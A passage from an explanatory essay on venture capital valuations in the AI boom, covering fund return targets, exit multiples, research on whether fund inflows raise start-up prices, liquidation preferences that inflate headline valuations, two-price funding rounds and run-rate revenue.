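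The investors checked the result against an imagined exit. As one told Peters, "we kind of work backwards." Another, at a firm with a $300 million fund, drew up four or five scenarios, such as a company reaching $100 million of revenue and selling for $1 billion, weighted each by its probability, and allowed for dilution. A third described a fund of 700 million that had to return 2.1 billion. Peters calculates that for one company to return all of it, the company would have to be worth 14 billion if the fund owned 15%, and 42 billion if it owned 5%. Including carried interest would raise these figures to about 16 billion and 49 billion. The largest British venture-backed exit at the time, the listing of the payments company Wise, was worth £7.96 billion.

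Peters contrasts this with discounting a company's expected cash flows, the method that other equity investors often use. The contrast is valid but less damning than it sounds, because a start-up with no revenue has no cash flows to discount, and the investor with the weighted scenarios was still making a forecast. But that forecast was of sale prices, so someone else would have to work out whether $1 billion was a sensible price for a company with $100 million of revenue.

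An ownership target pushes up a startup's valuation when the fund keeps the target and invests more money. If the investment is fixed at £5 million, a fund that insists on 20% rather than 10% is asking for a lower valuation, £25 million instead of £50 million. But if it persuades the founders to accept £10 million for the same 20%, the valuation doubles to £50 million, although the only change to the business is the extra cash. One of Peters' interviewees described this tactic, which investors use in competitive rounds to avoid settling for a smaller stake. The founders get twice the cash with no extra dilution, so they have little reason to object.

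A larger fund can afford to do this more often. Overpaying by £5 million costs a £100 million fund 5% of its capital and a £10 billion fund 0.05%. For the larger fund, the first investment may mainly be a way to get the right to invest far more later. Stanford counts five firms with multibillion-dollar funds among the 20 most active investors in American seed rounds, where such sums are trivial to them. Peters' interviewees complained that large late-stage funds were moving into early rounds and outbidding smaller ones. They were the competitors who were losing out, and all of them worked in one city during a boom. Peters accordingly treats the link between competition and high valuations as an association, since the growth of online platforms that could expand cheaply might also explain high prices. (Separating the effect of more money from the effect of better companies takes a different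 kind of study.)

The larger funds did not reliably succeed either. Peters reports that among 241 British funds that began investing between 2002 and 2022, 10% reached three times investors' money, counting estimated values, and 26% were worth less than investors had paid in. Some of the younger funds still had years to improve.

### The next buyer's multiple

A fund doesn't get to choose its exit multiple. Take again the company valued at $1 billion, or 20 times its revenue of $50 million, whose revenue then triples. If the multiple falls to 6.7 instead of 8, the company is worth

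$150 million × 6.7 = $1 billion

The business has tripled, but the investors have at best broken even. They have probably lost money, because the company will have sold new shares to pay for its growth. If the new shares came to 20% of the company, the multiple would have to be 8.3 for the early investors to break even.

To turn $800 million of investments into $3.5 billion, a fund has to get back an average of 4.4 times what it invests. For this company to return that multiple after the same dilution, it would have to be worth about $5.5 billion. At 20 times revenue, it would need $273 million of sales, five and a half times what it started with. At 6.7 times revenue, it would need $820 million, sixteen times its starting sales.

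A falling multiple isn't a sign that anyone has behaved foolishly. For a company whose cash grows at a steady rate for ever, there is a standard formula:

Value ÷ coming year's revenue = free cash flow as a share of revenue ÷ (return the buyer wants − growth rate)

If 30% of revenue ends up as free cash flow, the buyer wants a return of 9% a year and the cash grows by 4.5% a year, the multiple is 30 ÷ (9 − 4.5), or 6.7. A multiple of 20 would require the cash to grow by 7.5% a year forever, and the company would eventually outgrow the economy. A multiple of 20 therefore makes sense only for a company that will grow much faster for a while and then slow down. The multiple should fall as the period of fast growth runs out.

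The formula also shows how a company's price can fall while its business stays the same. If buyers start to want 12% a year instead of 9%, the multiple falls from 6.7 to 4, and the company with $150 million of revenue loses $400 million of its value. An owner who can wait can keep collecting the cash, but a venture fund near the end of its life may have to sell at the lower price. *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026) reports that, in sales of existing shares between investors, companies that last raised money in 2021 trade 59.1% below the price of that round. If a fund still valued its shares at the 2021 price and had to sell at that discount, it would get about 41 cents for each dollar of that value.

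A fund that has to sell its stake still has reason to care about the company's future cash flow if the buyer will value that cash flow carefully. This can hold through several resales, as long as each buyer expects that some later owner will keep the company for its cash flow. A seed investor with ten years to go is often in this position, because everyone will know far more about the business by the time of the sale.

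A buyer who expects to resell a company's shares before the company generates much cash may pay more than that future cash justifies. For example, a manager might think a company's future cash justifies a price of $1 billion, but see a 50% chance that a new investor will soon pay 15 times its $150 million of revenue, or $2.25 billion. If the alternative is a sale at $1 billion, the expected sale price is about $1.6 billion, so the manager can sensibly pay well over $1 billion without believing the company is worth that much. Late-stage investors who hope for a listing within a year or two have more opportunity to make this bet than seed investors do, and they invest the largest sums.

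### The case for very large funds

Most of the money is now in funds that need very large exits. NVCA reports that funds of $500 million or more raised 78.1% of the money that went to American venture funds in the first nine months of 2026, although they made up only 6% of the funds that closed. Managers on their fourth fund or later raised 88.2%. The *Q1 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026) reports that five firms raised 73.1% of the first-quarter total.

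Part of this concentration comes from other managers raising less. American venture funds raised $66.1 billion in 2025, down from nearly $223 billion in 2022, because investors wanted money back from earlier funds before committing more, according to Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Californian venture firm, still raised over $15 billion, including $6.75 billion for growth-stage companies. All American venture firms together had raised $45 billion in 2015, according to Walker's *A16z Raised 15 Billion as VC Concentrates at the Top* (Carta, 2026). Walker wrote that for funds this large to pay off, the value of exits over the next decade would have to break every previous record, and left open whether it would.

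The firm's founders think exits will be that large. In *New Funds, New Era*, a16z co-founder Horowitz (2024) writes that investors in 2009 believed only 15 companies a year would ever reach $100 million of revenue, and that these would produce almost all venture returns. Funds stayed small to suit that market, and Horowitz says this was correct at the time. If many more companies can now become very large, a fund can grow without lowering its standards.

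*顶尖风投谈“AI改变投资逻辑”* (Dong, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports comments that David George, who runs growth investments at a16z, made on a podcast in September 2026. George said that giving an ordinary software start-up too much money used to ruin it, because it would hire a thousand people who got in one another's way. He argued that an AI company can instead spend the money on computing power, which improves its product directly and adds to its lead. He put the value of a top exit at about $40 billion, up from $10 billion in the past.

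A16z has a financial interest in this argument because it earns fees and carried interest on the money it raises. George's guest, Aram Verdiyan of Accolade Partners, agreed with much of it, but Accolade invests in a16z's funds and Verdiyan used to work at a16z. George made a similar case with David Clark of VenCap, which invests in venture funds, in *Why $1B Exits are Dead* (George and Clark, 2026). These interests don't make the argument wrong, and people who have financed AI companies know how those companies spend money. Verdiyan also gave a figure that reflects poorly on the industry, saying that only 20 of 3,000 American venture firms had repeatedly returned three times investors' money over two decades.

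The argument answers one objection to large funds, that start-ups have no good use for so much capital. But investors need the spending to earn more than it costs, which is harder. If three rivals each spend $10 billion and end up with equally good models, they may have to compete on price, and then their customers get most of the benefit. George would presumably reply that the leader can keep raising more than its rivals. That helps the leader's investors but hurts a fund that backed one of the others.

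a16z's *AI's Capital Flywheel* (2026), an earlier podcast, offers evidence of demand. Investors in the internet boom paid for fibre-optic cable that nobody used for years, whereas today's AI chips are all busy. Busy chips show that customers want the product at its current price. They don't show that the price covers the cost, because a company can keep its chips busy by selling below cost with its investors' money. The same episode raises another possibility that matters for large funds. If the model developers can raise far more than all the companies that build on their models, a16z suggested, they may take over those companies' markets as well. A fund that owned both kinds of company would then gain on one and lose on the other.

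Some managers of large funds do stand to lose a lot if they are wrong. Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture firm, raised $6 billion for growth-stage companies in 2026, including $1.5 billion from its own managers and employees (Bloomberg, 2026, *Thiel's Founders Fund Raises $6 Billion in Its Largest-Ever Haul*). Their share is a quarter of the fund, compared with a usual stake of under 2%. Thrive Capital deliberately concentrates its money on a few companies and writes that it does not hedge. Its investments include OpenAI, Stripe and SpaceX (Davis, 2026, *Thrive raises $10B for new fund, its largest yet*), so it benefits directly when others accept high valuations for them.

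Even if exits are as large as these managers expect, a fund's return depends on the price it paid. JSV's old list of private financings has the AI company Anthropic at $19.4 billion. PitchBook and NVCA's *Q2 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026) gives its last known post-money valuation as $965 billion. Before dilution, a fund that bought at $965 billion and needs 4.4 times its investment would need Anthropic to be worth $4.2 trillion. A sale at $1 trillion would bring that fund a gain of less than 4%, while a fund that bought at $19.4 billion would get about fifty times its money, also before dilution.

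## Testing whether inflows of money raise prices

Anthropic's valuation rose about fiftyfold between those two prices. Investors may have bid it up because they had more money to place, or the company may really have become worth that much more. Funding grows in both cases, because good prospects attract money, so a chart of funding and valuations rising together can't show whether the money raised the valuations.

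Gompers and Lerner (2003), in *Short-Term America Revisited?*, use supply and demand to explain how venture funding responds to new opportunities. Investors supply money, and the demand comes from start-ups that can meet the return investors want. When a technology such as the web produces many good start-ups at once, the supply can't adjust quickly, because venture firms raise funds only every few years and invest them gradually. For a while, roughly the same amount of money is available to many more good companies, so returns go up. More money arrives later, and often too much.

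Venture fundraising grew rapidly in the mid-1990s, and many people in the business predicted that returns would fall. Returns rose instead, because the internet was creating opportunities faster than money was arriving. A surge of money is therefore weak evidence that prices are too high.

But the supply of venture capital can also grow for reasons unrelated to start-ups. Suppose a pension fund has $100 billion and keeps 5% of it in venture capital. If its other investments rise by $20 billion, 5% of the new total is $6 billion. The fund then promises another $1 billion to venture funds, although no start-up has improved. Janeway and colleagues add that limited partners tend to commit more after high returns, which mostly reflect investments made seven to ten years earlier. Money can also keep coming after investors want to cut back. Many did after the stock market crash of 1987, yet the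 flow into venture funds kept rising until the end of 1989.

To separate the two explanations, a researcher needs an inflow that start-ups' own prospects did not cause. If prices rise after such an inflow, the money probably raised them. The researcher can also check how the companies later performed. If high prices reflected better prospects, the companies that sold shares at those prices should have done better.

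### What Gompers and Lerner found

The best-known test is Gompers and Lerner's *Money chasing deals?* (2000), which covers more than 4,000 financing rounds between 1987 and 1995. It compares the valuation in each round with the amount of money that had gone into venture funds over the previous year. When inflows doubled, valuations rose by 7% to 20%.

Valuations might have been higher in those years because better companies were raising money or because the whole stock market was high. Gompers and Lerner therefore controlled for each company's characteristics and for the valuations of listed companies. They also compared changes in inflows with changes in valuations, which removes any long upward trend the two shared. The effect remained after both checks.

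Neither check accounts for good prospects that investors could see at the time but that don't appear in the data. To address this, the researchers used the money going into buyout funds as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects venture inflows but has no other connection with start-up prices. Limited partners often decide how much to put into private equity as a whole, so when they raise that amount, both buyout and venture funds receive more. Many of the companies that buyout funds buy are in old industries such as manufacturing, and a promising new internet technology gives investors little reason to invest in them.

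The researcher first estimates how much of the rise and fall in venture inflows buyout inflows can predict. The predicted part should mostly reflect investors' general appetite for private equity. The researcher then checks whether start-up valuations rise with that part alone. Gompers and Lerner found that they did.

The method fails if something else, such as low interest rates, links buyout funds to start-up prices. Low rates help buyout funds, which borrow heavily, and raise the present value of cash that a start-up may earn in ten years. Start-up prices could then rise along with buyout fundraising even without a bidding war. Controlling for the valuations of listed companies removes some of this problem, but probably not all of it.

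Two further results support the idea that investors were competing for a limited number of good companies. Inflows raised prices most in the states with the most venture activity, where more investors would have been bidding for the same start-ups. Higher valuations were also not followed by greater success. Kaserer and Diller (2004), in *What Drives Cash Flow Based European Private Equity Returns?*, consider this second result the most important evidence that money was driving prices, although they say the study could not conclusively establish the direction of causation.

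At the pace of the first nine months of 2026, US venture funds would raise about $145 billion in the full year, slightly more than twice the 2025 total. By the old estimate, that would raise valuations by 8% to 23%. At the top of that range, an investor would pay $1.23 billion for a company worth $1 billion, which is a costly mistake but far smaller than a fiftyfold rise. Even at 20% per doubling, inflows would have to double more than 21 times, growing over two-million-fold, to multiply a price by fifty.

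The estimate may be too low for AI. It is an average across start-ups of all kinds in a much smaller market. In 2026, most of the money is going to one sector, and a good deal of it doesn't pass through venture funds. The sample also includes only rounds with a reported valuation, which may not be typical. Still, inflows could account for most of the rise in AI valuations only if their effect were far stronger than the one Gompers and Lerner measured.

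### Whether hot markets fund worse companies

If inflows raise prices but the companies are no better, investing in a fashionable sector should usually be a mistake. A 2008 study by Gompers, Kovner, Lerner and Scharfstein, which Janeway and colleagues summarise, found that experienced investors were an exception between 1975 and 1998. When the stock market signalled opportunities in an industry, the venture firms with the most experience of that industry invested more in it, and their investments did no worse as a result.

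Specialists can apparently use share prices to recognise real opportunities, and a firm that chooses well can afford to pay somewhat more. But Janeway and colleagues cite earlier work by Lerner showing that experienced venture investors were particularly good at taking companies public at market peaks. Some of the good results may therefore have come from selling at high prices, at the buyers' expense. The data also end in 1998, before the final and most extreme part of the internet boom.

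The stock market can mislead investors even about an industry that is growing. Venture investors financed 19 disk-drive companies in the early 1980s, making two thirds of these investments in 1982 and 1983, while the shares of listed computer hardware companies were soaring. The industry's sales grew from $27 million in 1978 to $1.3 billion in 1983, but the average listed disk-drive company lost 68% of its value between October 1983 and December 1984. Gompers and Lerner suggest that in cases like this, investors value each company as if it were the only one in its market.

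In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) found that start-ups funded in booms fail more often but have bigger successes. They studied 12,285 American start-ups that first raised venture money between 1985 and 2004. They followed the companies until the end of 2010 and compared those first funded in busy quarters with those first funded in quiet ones.

| | Busy quarters | Quiet quarters |
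|---|---|---|
| Start-ups funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Share that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Share that went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at listing* | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents in the three years after first funding* | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent over three years* | 8.4 | 5.5 |

*Only companies that went public. The value excludes money raised in the listing.

A high failure rate could mean that investors had become careless and backed worse companies, or that they had backed riskier ones. Worse companies would also have smaller successes, while riskier companies would be worth more if they succeeded. The table looks more like the second pattern, which held when Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared companies in the same industry that went public in the same year. After these adjustments, the gap in value was much smaller, but the gap in failure rates was about as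 wide as in the table. Moving from a fairly quiet quarter (the 25th percentile) to a fairly busy one (the 75th) raised the chance of failure from 20% to 35% and the value at listing by $54 million, or about 17% of the average.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf then used buyout funds in much the same way as Gompers and Lerner, measuring how much these funds had raised five to eight quarters before each start-up's first round. The pattern became stronger, which suggests that plentiful money changes what investors choose to fund. They reason, sensibly, that a company with an untested idea may need several more rounds to show that the idea works, so an early investor will take that chance more readily when later investors are likely to have money.

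It is less clear whether the bigger successes made up for the extra failures. From the table, listings were worth an average of $37.6 million per start-up funded in a busy quarter (10% of $376 million), 45% more than the $26 million per start-up funded in a quiet one. But some of the busy-quarter companies listed at the inflated prices of the internet boom. If their value at listing was only 17% higher than in quiet quarters, the busy-quarter average falls to $23.4 million, below the quiet-quarter figure. This rough calculation ignores acquisitions and the cost of the investments. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf did not have the data to calculate returns either, but their results suggest that only experienced investors made money from the more novel companies. Less experienced investors had more failures in busy periods without clearly larger successes.

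These results also complicate the earlier finding that higher valuations were not associated with greater success. A measure that only counts how many companies succeed would miss that the successes were bigger, and bigger successes might partly justify a higher price.

The evidence on innovation is also mixed. Gompers and Lerner (2003) examined patents in 20 manufacturing industries from 1965 to 1992 and found that venture capital's effect on patenting was about 15% weaker in booms. They defined booms as the top 1% of yearly industry figures, or about six cases out of 560. They also give examples of waste, such as the nine competing online pet food suppliers that investors financed during the internet boom. A boom could produce more inventive winners while the average dollar achieves less, because so much money goes to failures and near copies.

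### Funds that enter new industries too late

Mahdikhani (2025) argues in *Why Venture Later?* that venture managers' incentives send money into new technology too late, whereas critics of those incentives usually complain that they send too much. The median fund in the study first invested in a new sector about 5.6 years after the sector appeared, but risk-adjusted returns were highest for entry at about 2.3 years. As a sector matured, fewer companies failed, but each success paid less because more investors had crowded in.

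In Mahdikhani's model, a manager raises two funds in succession. With the first, the manager decides how much to invest in a new sector and how closely to monitor the companies in it. Close monitoring produces reliable information about the sector's quality, but it is expensive, and limited partners can't verify it or pay for it directly. Managers therefore monitor too little, learn too little from their early investments, and put too small a share of the second fund into the sector. Even a manager who has learned a lot may not be able to raise enough money for the second fund if investors are cautious at the time.

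The mechanism is plausible, but the estimates are not very reliable. Mahdikhani used 1,790 pairs of first and second funds from 1995 to 2023, so the results may not apply to established firms. Some of the delay may reflect when funds began, since a fund raised in a sector's fourth year couldn't have invested in its second. The October 2025 draft also gives two inconsistent figures for the cost of the delay, nearly $40 billion a year and about $37 billion over the whole period. It labels some of its descriptive figures as placeholders.

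Fund managers can easily both enter an industry late and overpay. If they hesitate for years and then all arrive together, they will face competition to fund most companies. AI already receives more than four fifths of American start-up investment, so in 2026 any harm from hesitation probably falls mainly on other new industries.

### How the law let in more money

Changes in the law can increase the supply of venture capital even when start-ups have not improved. Until 1979, American pension funds largely stayed out of venture capital because their managers had a legal duty to invest prudently, and a single start-up seemed too risky to meet that standard. The Department of Labor then clarified that managers could consider how a risky investment fitted into a diversified portfolio. In the 1980s, company pension funds began to commit small percentages of their assets, and public ones followed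 about a decade later. These commitments added up to a great deal of money because the funds were so large.

The National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996 affected older start-ups by making it easier for private companies to raise large sums, partly by exempting many private share sales from separate registration in each state. It also let private investment funds accept a larger number of wealthy investors and institutions without following the rules for mutual funds. According to work by Ewens and Farre-Mensa that Janeway and colleagues review, the act is one reason start-ups now stay private much longer. Among companies that go public, the median age at listing has nearly doubled.

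Ewens and Farre-Mensa also found that founders have kept larger stakes since the mid-2000s, in part because late-stage investors have paid extremely high valuations. This is consistent with deregulation having brought in more buyers. But a start-up that stays private for ten years is usually a bigger business than one that lists after five, so late-stage valuations would have risen even if investors had paid the same multiples as before. The effect of the 1996 law is also hard to isolate because the internet was spreading at the same time.

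Extra money need not raise prices if investors use it to fund more companies. Research by Bernstein and co-authors, also in the review, suggests that they have not been doing so. As late-stage money grew after 2014, the number of start-ups receiving early-stage money fell, and it fell most in the sectors where late-stage money had grown most. The researchers argue that the few partners who control late-stage money can't look after many more companies, so they make larger investments instead. Early investors then prefer to back the same start-up, one that already looks promising, because the start-up that attracts a huge later round will have an advantage over its rivals. This could well apply to AI, since very large funds now raise most of the money.

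### Checking a current AI round

These comparisons can be tried on a single funding round. Suppose an AI company was valued at $2 billion last year and is now valued at $9 billion, four and a half times as much. Its revenue has grown from $100 million to $300 million, so its multiple has risen from 20 to 30. Meanwhile, the multiples of similar listed companies have risen by 20%. The increase then breaks down as follows:

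4.5 = 3 (revenue growth) × 1.2 (change in public multiples) × 1.25 (what is left)

Inflows could explain the remaining 25%, which is a little more than Gompers and Lerner would have predicted from a doubling of inflows. So could better prospects, if buyers now have good reason to expect faster growth or higher profit margins than they did a year ago. The next step is to check whether more money has become available and, if so, where it came from.

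| What to compare | Suggests better prospects | Suggests an inflow of money | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation and company growth | Revenue explains most of the rise, and margins hold up | The multiple rises although growth and margins do not improve | Venture money can create revenue, when start-ups buy from one another or sell below cost |
| Private and public multiples | Both rise by similar amounts | The private multiple rises much more | Listed companies may be overpriced too, as disk-drive makers were |
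| Valuation and fund inflows | The company's results improve before the money arrives | Money arrives first, for reasons unrelated to AI | Fund totals leave out direct investors, and managers may invest the money years later |
| AI and other private investments | Only AI companies receive more money and higher multiples | Buyout funds and other start-ups do too | Investors may simply have become too enthusiastic about AI |

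The last comparison is the closest an outsider can get to the buyout-fund test. The *2025 Venture Capital Report* from Gunderson Dettmer, a law firm that works with start-ups, shows that AI companies accounted for 48% to 63% of deals, depending on the stage. They received 57% of the money at series B and 76% at series D and later. These figures imply that the average late-stage AI round was between 1.9 and 3.4 times as large as the average for other companies. That doesn't look like an inflow of money that lifts all start-ups equally. However, AI companies may raise more because they need to buy computing power or because investors are urging them to take more. Knowing how much each company originally asked for, and whether it accepted more money for the same percentage of its shares, would help distinguish between these explanations.

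## Reading a headline valuation

These comparisons use the company's announced valuation, which can be well above what the whole company is worth. This figure is usually the post-money valuation, which counts every share at the price of the newest ones, even though those normally come with some protection against losses that other shares lack.

Suppose an investor pays $100 million for 100 million new shares in an AI start-up, at $1 each. Founders, employees and earlier investors hold another 900 million shares, so the headline valuation is $1 billion and the new investor owns 10%. For simplicity, assume that only the new investor has any protection.

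The most common protection is a liquidation preference, the right to take money out of a sale before other shareholders get any. If a larger company buys the start-up for $300 million, a 10% stake would bring in $30 million. The investor uses the preference and takes $100 million instead, which leaves the others with 22 cents a share rather than 30 cents. The investor can also convert the preferred shares into ordinary ones, and will do so once 10% of the price is worth more than $100 million. In any sale for at least $100 million, the investor therefore receives

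the larger of $100 million and 10% × sale price

The start-up could lose 90% of its headline value before this investor lost a cent.

A stock market listing is different, because preferred shares usually turn into ordinary shares automatically. If the start-up lists at $600 million, the 10% stake is worth only $60 million. But some investors negotiate a guaranteed return in a listing, known as an IPO ratchet. If the guarantee is for the original $100 million, the start-up must give the investor free shares until its stake reaches

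$100 million ÷ $600 million = 16.7%

This takes 80 million extra shares. Each share is then worth 56 cents instead of 60, so the other shareholders lose $40 million to the investor.

If the start-up sells or lists for $3 billion, every share is worth $3 and the protections make no difference. Their value depends on how likely a bad outcome is. A careful buyer would still pay less than $1 for a share without the protections, so the whole company is worth less than $1 billion.

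### Estimating the overstatement

*Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) estimates the size of this effect for 135 American unicorns. Press reports rarely mention investors' protections, but companies set them out in charters they file with the state. The researchers and a team of lawyers and law students read these charters and recorded what each class of shareholder would receive in a sale or a listing.

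They then worked backwards from the price of the newest shares, assuming that investors had paid a fair price for them. Their model covers a wide range of future exit values and dates, and the contracts determine who would get what in each case. They looked for the company value at which the newest shares, including their protections, would be worth exactly what investors had paid. The same calculation gives a value for every other class of share.

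Gornall and Strebulaev also used the example of $100 million invested at a $1 billion valuation. In their version, earlier investors have put in $50 million and have the same liquidation preference as the new ones. The company is worth $771 million, so the headline overstates its value by 30%. Part of the gap arises because the formula counts shares set aside for future employees, which nobody owns yet. Without those shares, the overstatement would be 23%. The table shows what happens when the new investors get one further protection.

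| Protection for the newest investors | Share of the 135 unicorns | Estimated value behind a $1 billion headline |
|---|---|---|
| Money back in a sale (the standard term) | Nearly all | $771 million |
| First claim, ahead of all other shareholders | 30% | $736 million |
| No forced conversion if a listing would lose them more than half their money | 24% | $678 million |
| Money back in a sale, plus a share of what is left | 12% | $652 million |
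| Money back in a listing | 15% | $639 million |
| Double their money back in a sale | 7%* | $514 million |

*Investors who were due more than their money back, though not always double.

Across the 135 companies, the headline valuation was on average 48% above the estimated value, so the typical company was worth about a third less than its headline (1 ÷ 1.48 ≈ 0.68). In 14 cases the headline was more than double the estimate. The price of the newest share was 56% above the estimated value of an ordinary share. After the correction, 65 of the 135 were no longer unicorns, partly because many had only just qualified. The median headline was $1.5 billion.

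The largest companies had smaller percentage gaps between headline and estimated value. The average headline valuation was $4.1 billion and the average estimate was $3.2 billion, so the 135 headline valuations combined were about 28% too high. Uber's was 12% too high, because its newest investors had few special rights. Cutting every large AI company's valuation by a third would therefore be a mistake.

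The payments company Square was at the other extreme. In October 2014 it sold shares at $15.46, which gave it a headline valuation of $6 billion. It promised the buyers at least their money back if the company was sold and $18.56 a share if it listed. Gornall and Strebulaev put the company's value at $2.2 billion. Square listed a year later at $9 a share, which valued it at $2.66 billion before the new money it raised, and had to give the protected investors extra shares worth $93 million.

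A company can report a higher valuation while its value is falling. In 2008, during the financial crisis and after several failed launches, SpaceX raised money at a valuation 36% higher than in its previous round. It promised the new investors twice their money back in a sale. By the researchers' estimate, the company's value had fallen by 67%. They do not accuse SpaceX of manipulating the figure, since investors may have demanded those terms in a bad year. SpaceX's later success also shows that an overstated valuation doesn't mean a company will fail.

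### How far to trust the estimates

The method's central assumption is that the newest investors paid a fair price. If enthusiasm for AI leads them to overpay, the estimated value will also be too high. The method corrects a valuation for contract terms, so it can't show whether a company is part of a hype cycle.

The model also assumes that the value of these companies is extremely volatile, that they take four years on average to reach an exit, and that later funding rounds don't shift wealth between existing investors. The last assumption is sometimes false, because new investors may insist that earlier ones give up their protections when a company is desperate for money. When Gornall and Strebulaev assumed this happens a quarter of the time, which they regard as extreme, the median overstatement fell from 37% to 28%. It fell to 27% if investors never used their rights to block a listing,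 and to 23% if companies always chose between a sale and a listing to suit ordinary shareholders. Some other changes raised it, to as much as 48%. Some overstatement remained in every test, although most tests changed only one assumption at a time, and several assumptions could be wrong in the same direction.

The stronger protections have value even if investors seldom use them, just as fire insurance has value even if the house never burns down. Here, the other shareholders provide the insurance. Gornall and Strebulaev accepted in a 2017 version of the paper that investors seldom use these protections, because they only matter when things go badly.

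Tax valuations offer a rough comparison. American start-ups have their ordinary shares valued separately to set the price at which employees can buy them. According to one provider, the newest share price at the median series C company is 186% above the value of an ordinary share, a much wider gap than the researchers found among unicorns. But companies often press for low tax valuations so that they can offer employees a lower purchase price. The true gap may well lie between the two.

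Among 51 companies in the sample that were later sold, listed or closed, the valuations of the fifth with the worst results had been overstated by an average of 113%, compared with 43% for the fifth with the best. The sample is small, and generous protections may not have caused the poor results. A struggling company may have to offer them to avoid announcing a lower price, so an investor should treat them as a warning.

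All of these funding rounds took place before February 2017, so the 48% is not an estimate for the AI companies of 2026. Popular AI companies can probably refuse the strongest protections, because investors are competing to buy their shares. An analyst could repeat the calculation for any company whose charter contains enough detail, but some charters don't, such as Stripe's, which left out the price of its shares. Strebulaev and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Challenges in the Valuation of VC Backed Companies*, explain that the method needs a fair price for at least one class of shares and an estimate of how volatile the company's value is. In many recent AI rounds, investors paid two different prices, which makes a fair price hard to find.

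### Rounds sold at two prices

Suppose a start-up sells $90 million of shares at a $450 million valuation and, a few days later, another $10 million at $1 billion. It announces that it has raised $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion. But the first sale was for 20% of the company and the second for 1%, so the effective valuation is

$100 million ÷ 21% = $476 million

This calculation ignores dilution. The second sale reduces the first stake to 19.8%, which raises the effective valuation to $481 million. The result depends heavily on how much investors put in at each price. If they had put in $60 million at the higher price instead of $10 million, the effective valuation would be $605 million, allowing for dilution.

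Reporters have described several AI deals of this kind. The Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by The Currency, found that the AI start-up Serval sold shares to the venture firm Sequoia at a valuation below $400 million, days before announcing a round at more than $1 billion. *Why AI Startups Are Selling the Same Equity at Two Different Prices*, a March 2026 TechCrunch article by Temkin, describes a round by Aaru, which uses AI to simulate customers. The venture firm Redpoint invested most of its money at a $450 million valuation and the rest at $1 billion, the same valuation as other investors.

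According to Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream*, Starcloud, which plans data centres in space, announced $170 million of funding at a $1.1 billion valuation. The company mentioned two stages in its press release but left out that the venture firm Benchmark had invested in the first at a $250 million valuation, days before the second.

It is unclear how common these deals are. One investor told Newcomer that they made up about 25% of the deals he had seen in recent months, and six others gave similar accounts. Foley & Lardner's *The Art of the Two-Step*, an article by the start-up lawyer Louis Lehot, cites a Carta count of just 20 in the previous six to twelve months. Carta's data may cover only part of the market, and the investors Newcomer interviewed may mostly look at fashionable companies, where the practice is likely to be more common.

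The idea of charging investors different prices in one round predates the recent AI deals. Fortune (2012) suggested that founders raising up to $1 million at a $5 million valuation could offer the first $150,000 at half that valuation, to reward the investors who committed first. The discounts in the recent AI deals are larger and go to famous firms.

There are reasonable arguments for such a discount. A well-known investor can help a young company recruit staff and win customers, so the company may be paying for that help with cheaper shares. Lehot adds that an important event between the two sales, such as a major new contract, justifies a higher second price. The later investors also did pay the higher price. Even so, a small sale at a $1 billion valuation is weak evidence that anyone would buy the whole company for that amount, especially if the buyers wanted to get into a popular deal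 and had a liquidation preference to limit their losses.

The dispute is mostly about disclosure. Brendan Foody, who runs the AI-training company Mercor, wrote that he had seen half a dozen rounds in which Sequoia invested in two stages and everyone pretended it had paid only the higher price. He called this "deceptive". A Sequoia partner replied that the practice was rare. If an announcement gave both prices and the amount invested at each, readers could calculate the effective valuation.

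### When run-rate revenue misleads

A company can also make a high valuation look more reasonable by quoting run-rate revenue, which is often a single month's revenue multiplied by 12. If an AI company sold $5 million last month, its run rate is $60 million, and a valuation of $1.2 billion is 20 times revenue. But suppose $1.5 million of those sales came from pilots, which are short trials that customers may not continue, and $0.5 million from one-off set-up fees. The remaining $3 million gives a run rate of $36 million, and the valuation is about 33 times that.

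AI companies can grow so fast that their customers have had no chance to renew. Garfinkle (2025), in *AI startup valuations are doubling and tripling within months*, reports that Lovable, whose product lets people create software by describing it, went from nothing to $17 million of annual recurring revenue in three months. That equals about $1.4 million of revenue a month. If sales grew steadily, Lovable had taken in less than $3 million by then, and no customer could have renewed a yearly contract. The $17 million figure therefore couldn't show whether Lovable would keep its customers. Garfinkle suggests being suspicious of annual recurring revenue in general, but also quotes an investor who regards the growth of some AI companies as unprecedented.

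Anthropic shows how large the difference can become. In March 2026, the newsletter StrictlyVC relayed a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's run rate was close to $20 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Its actual sales over the previous twelve months must have been much lower. Even if it had sold at the $9 billion rate for the last ten months of 2025 and at the $20 billion rate in January and February, the total would have been

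$9 billion × 10/12 + $20 billion × 2/12 = $10.8 billion

A valuation multiple based on the run rate would therefore have been little more than half of one based on the past year's sales, at most. Neither is the correct multiple. If Anthropic merely kept up its latest pace it would sell $20 billion over the next year, and if it kept growing it would sell more. But a run rate assumes that nothing will go wrong, and this one predated the Pentagon's decision to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. (Audited accounts, where they exist, are a better check on past sales.)

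Sales between start-ups are harder to judge. If two companies each buy $1 million of services a month from the other, both can add $12 million to their run rates without any cash coming in from outside. Both may need the services, but they may also stop buying at the same time if funding becomes scarce. A less extreme version is a start-up whose main customers are AI companies spending investors' money. According to *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies* in The Information, documents show that Mercor's growth depends on the largest AI companies. Garfinkle reports that Mercor's valuation rose from $2 billion to $10 billion between February and October 2025. Its customers may have good reasons to keep buying, but its revenue is not independent evidence of demand for AI from the rest of the economy.

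### Who gains from a high valuation

Founders gain most directly, because a higher price lets them raise the same money while giving up less of the company. Lehot writes that the publicity also attracts staff and customers, and the venture investor Jason Shuman told Temkin that a huge valuation can scare other investors away from competitors. Max Altman of Saga Ventures told Garfinkle about a similar strategy, in which a start-up takes money from the best funds so that its rivals can't. If this works, a high valuation can slightly improve the business being valued.

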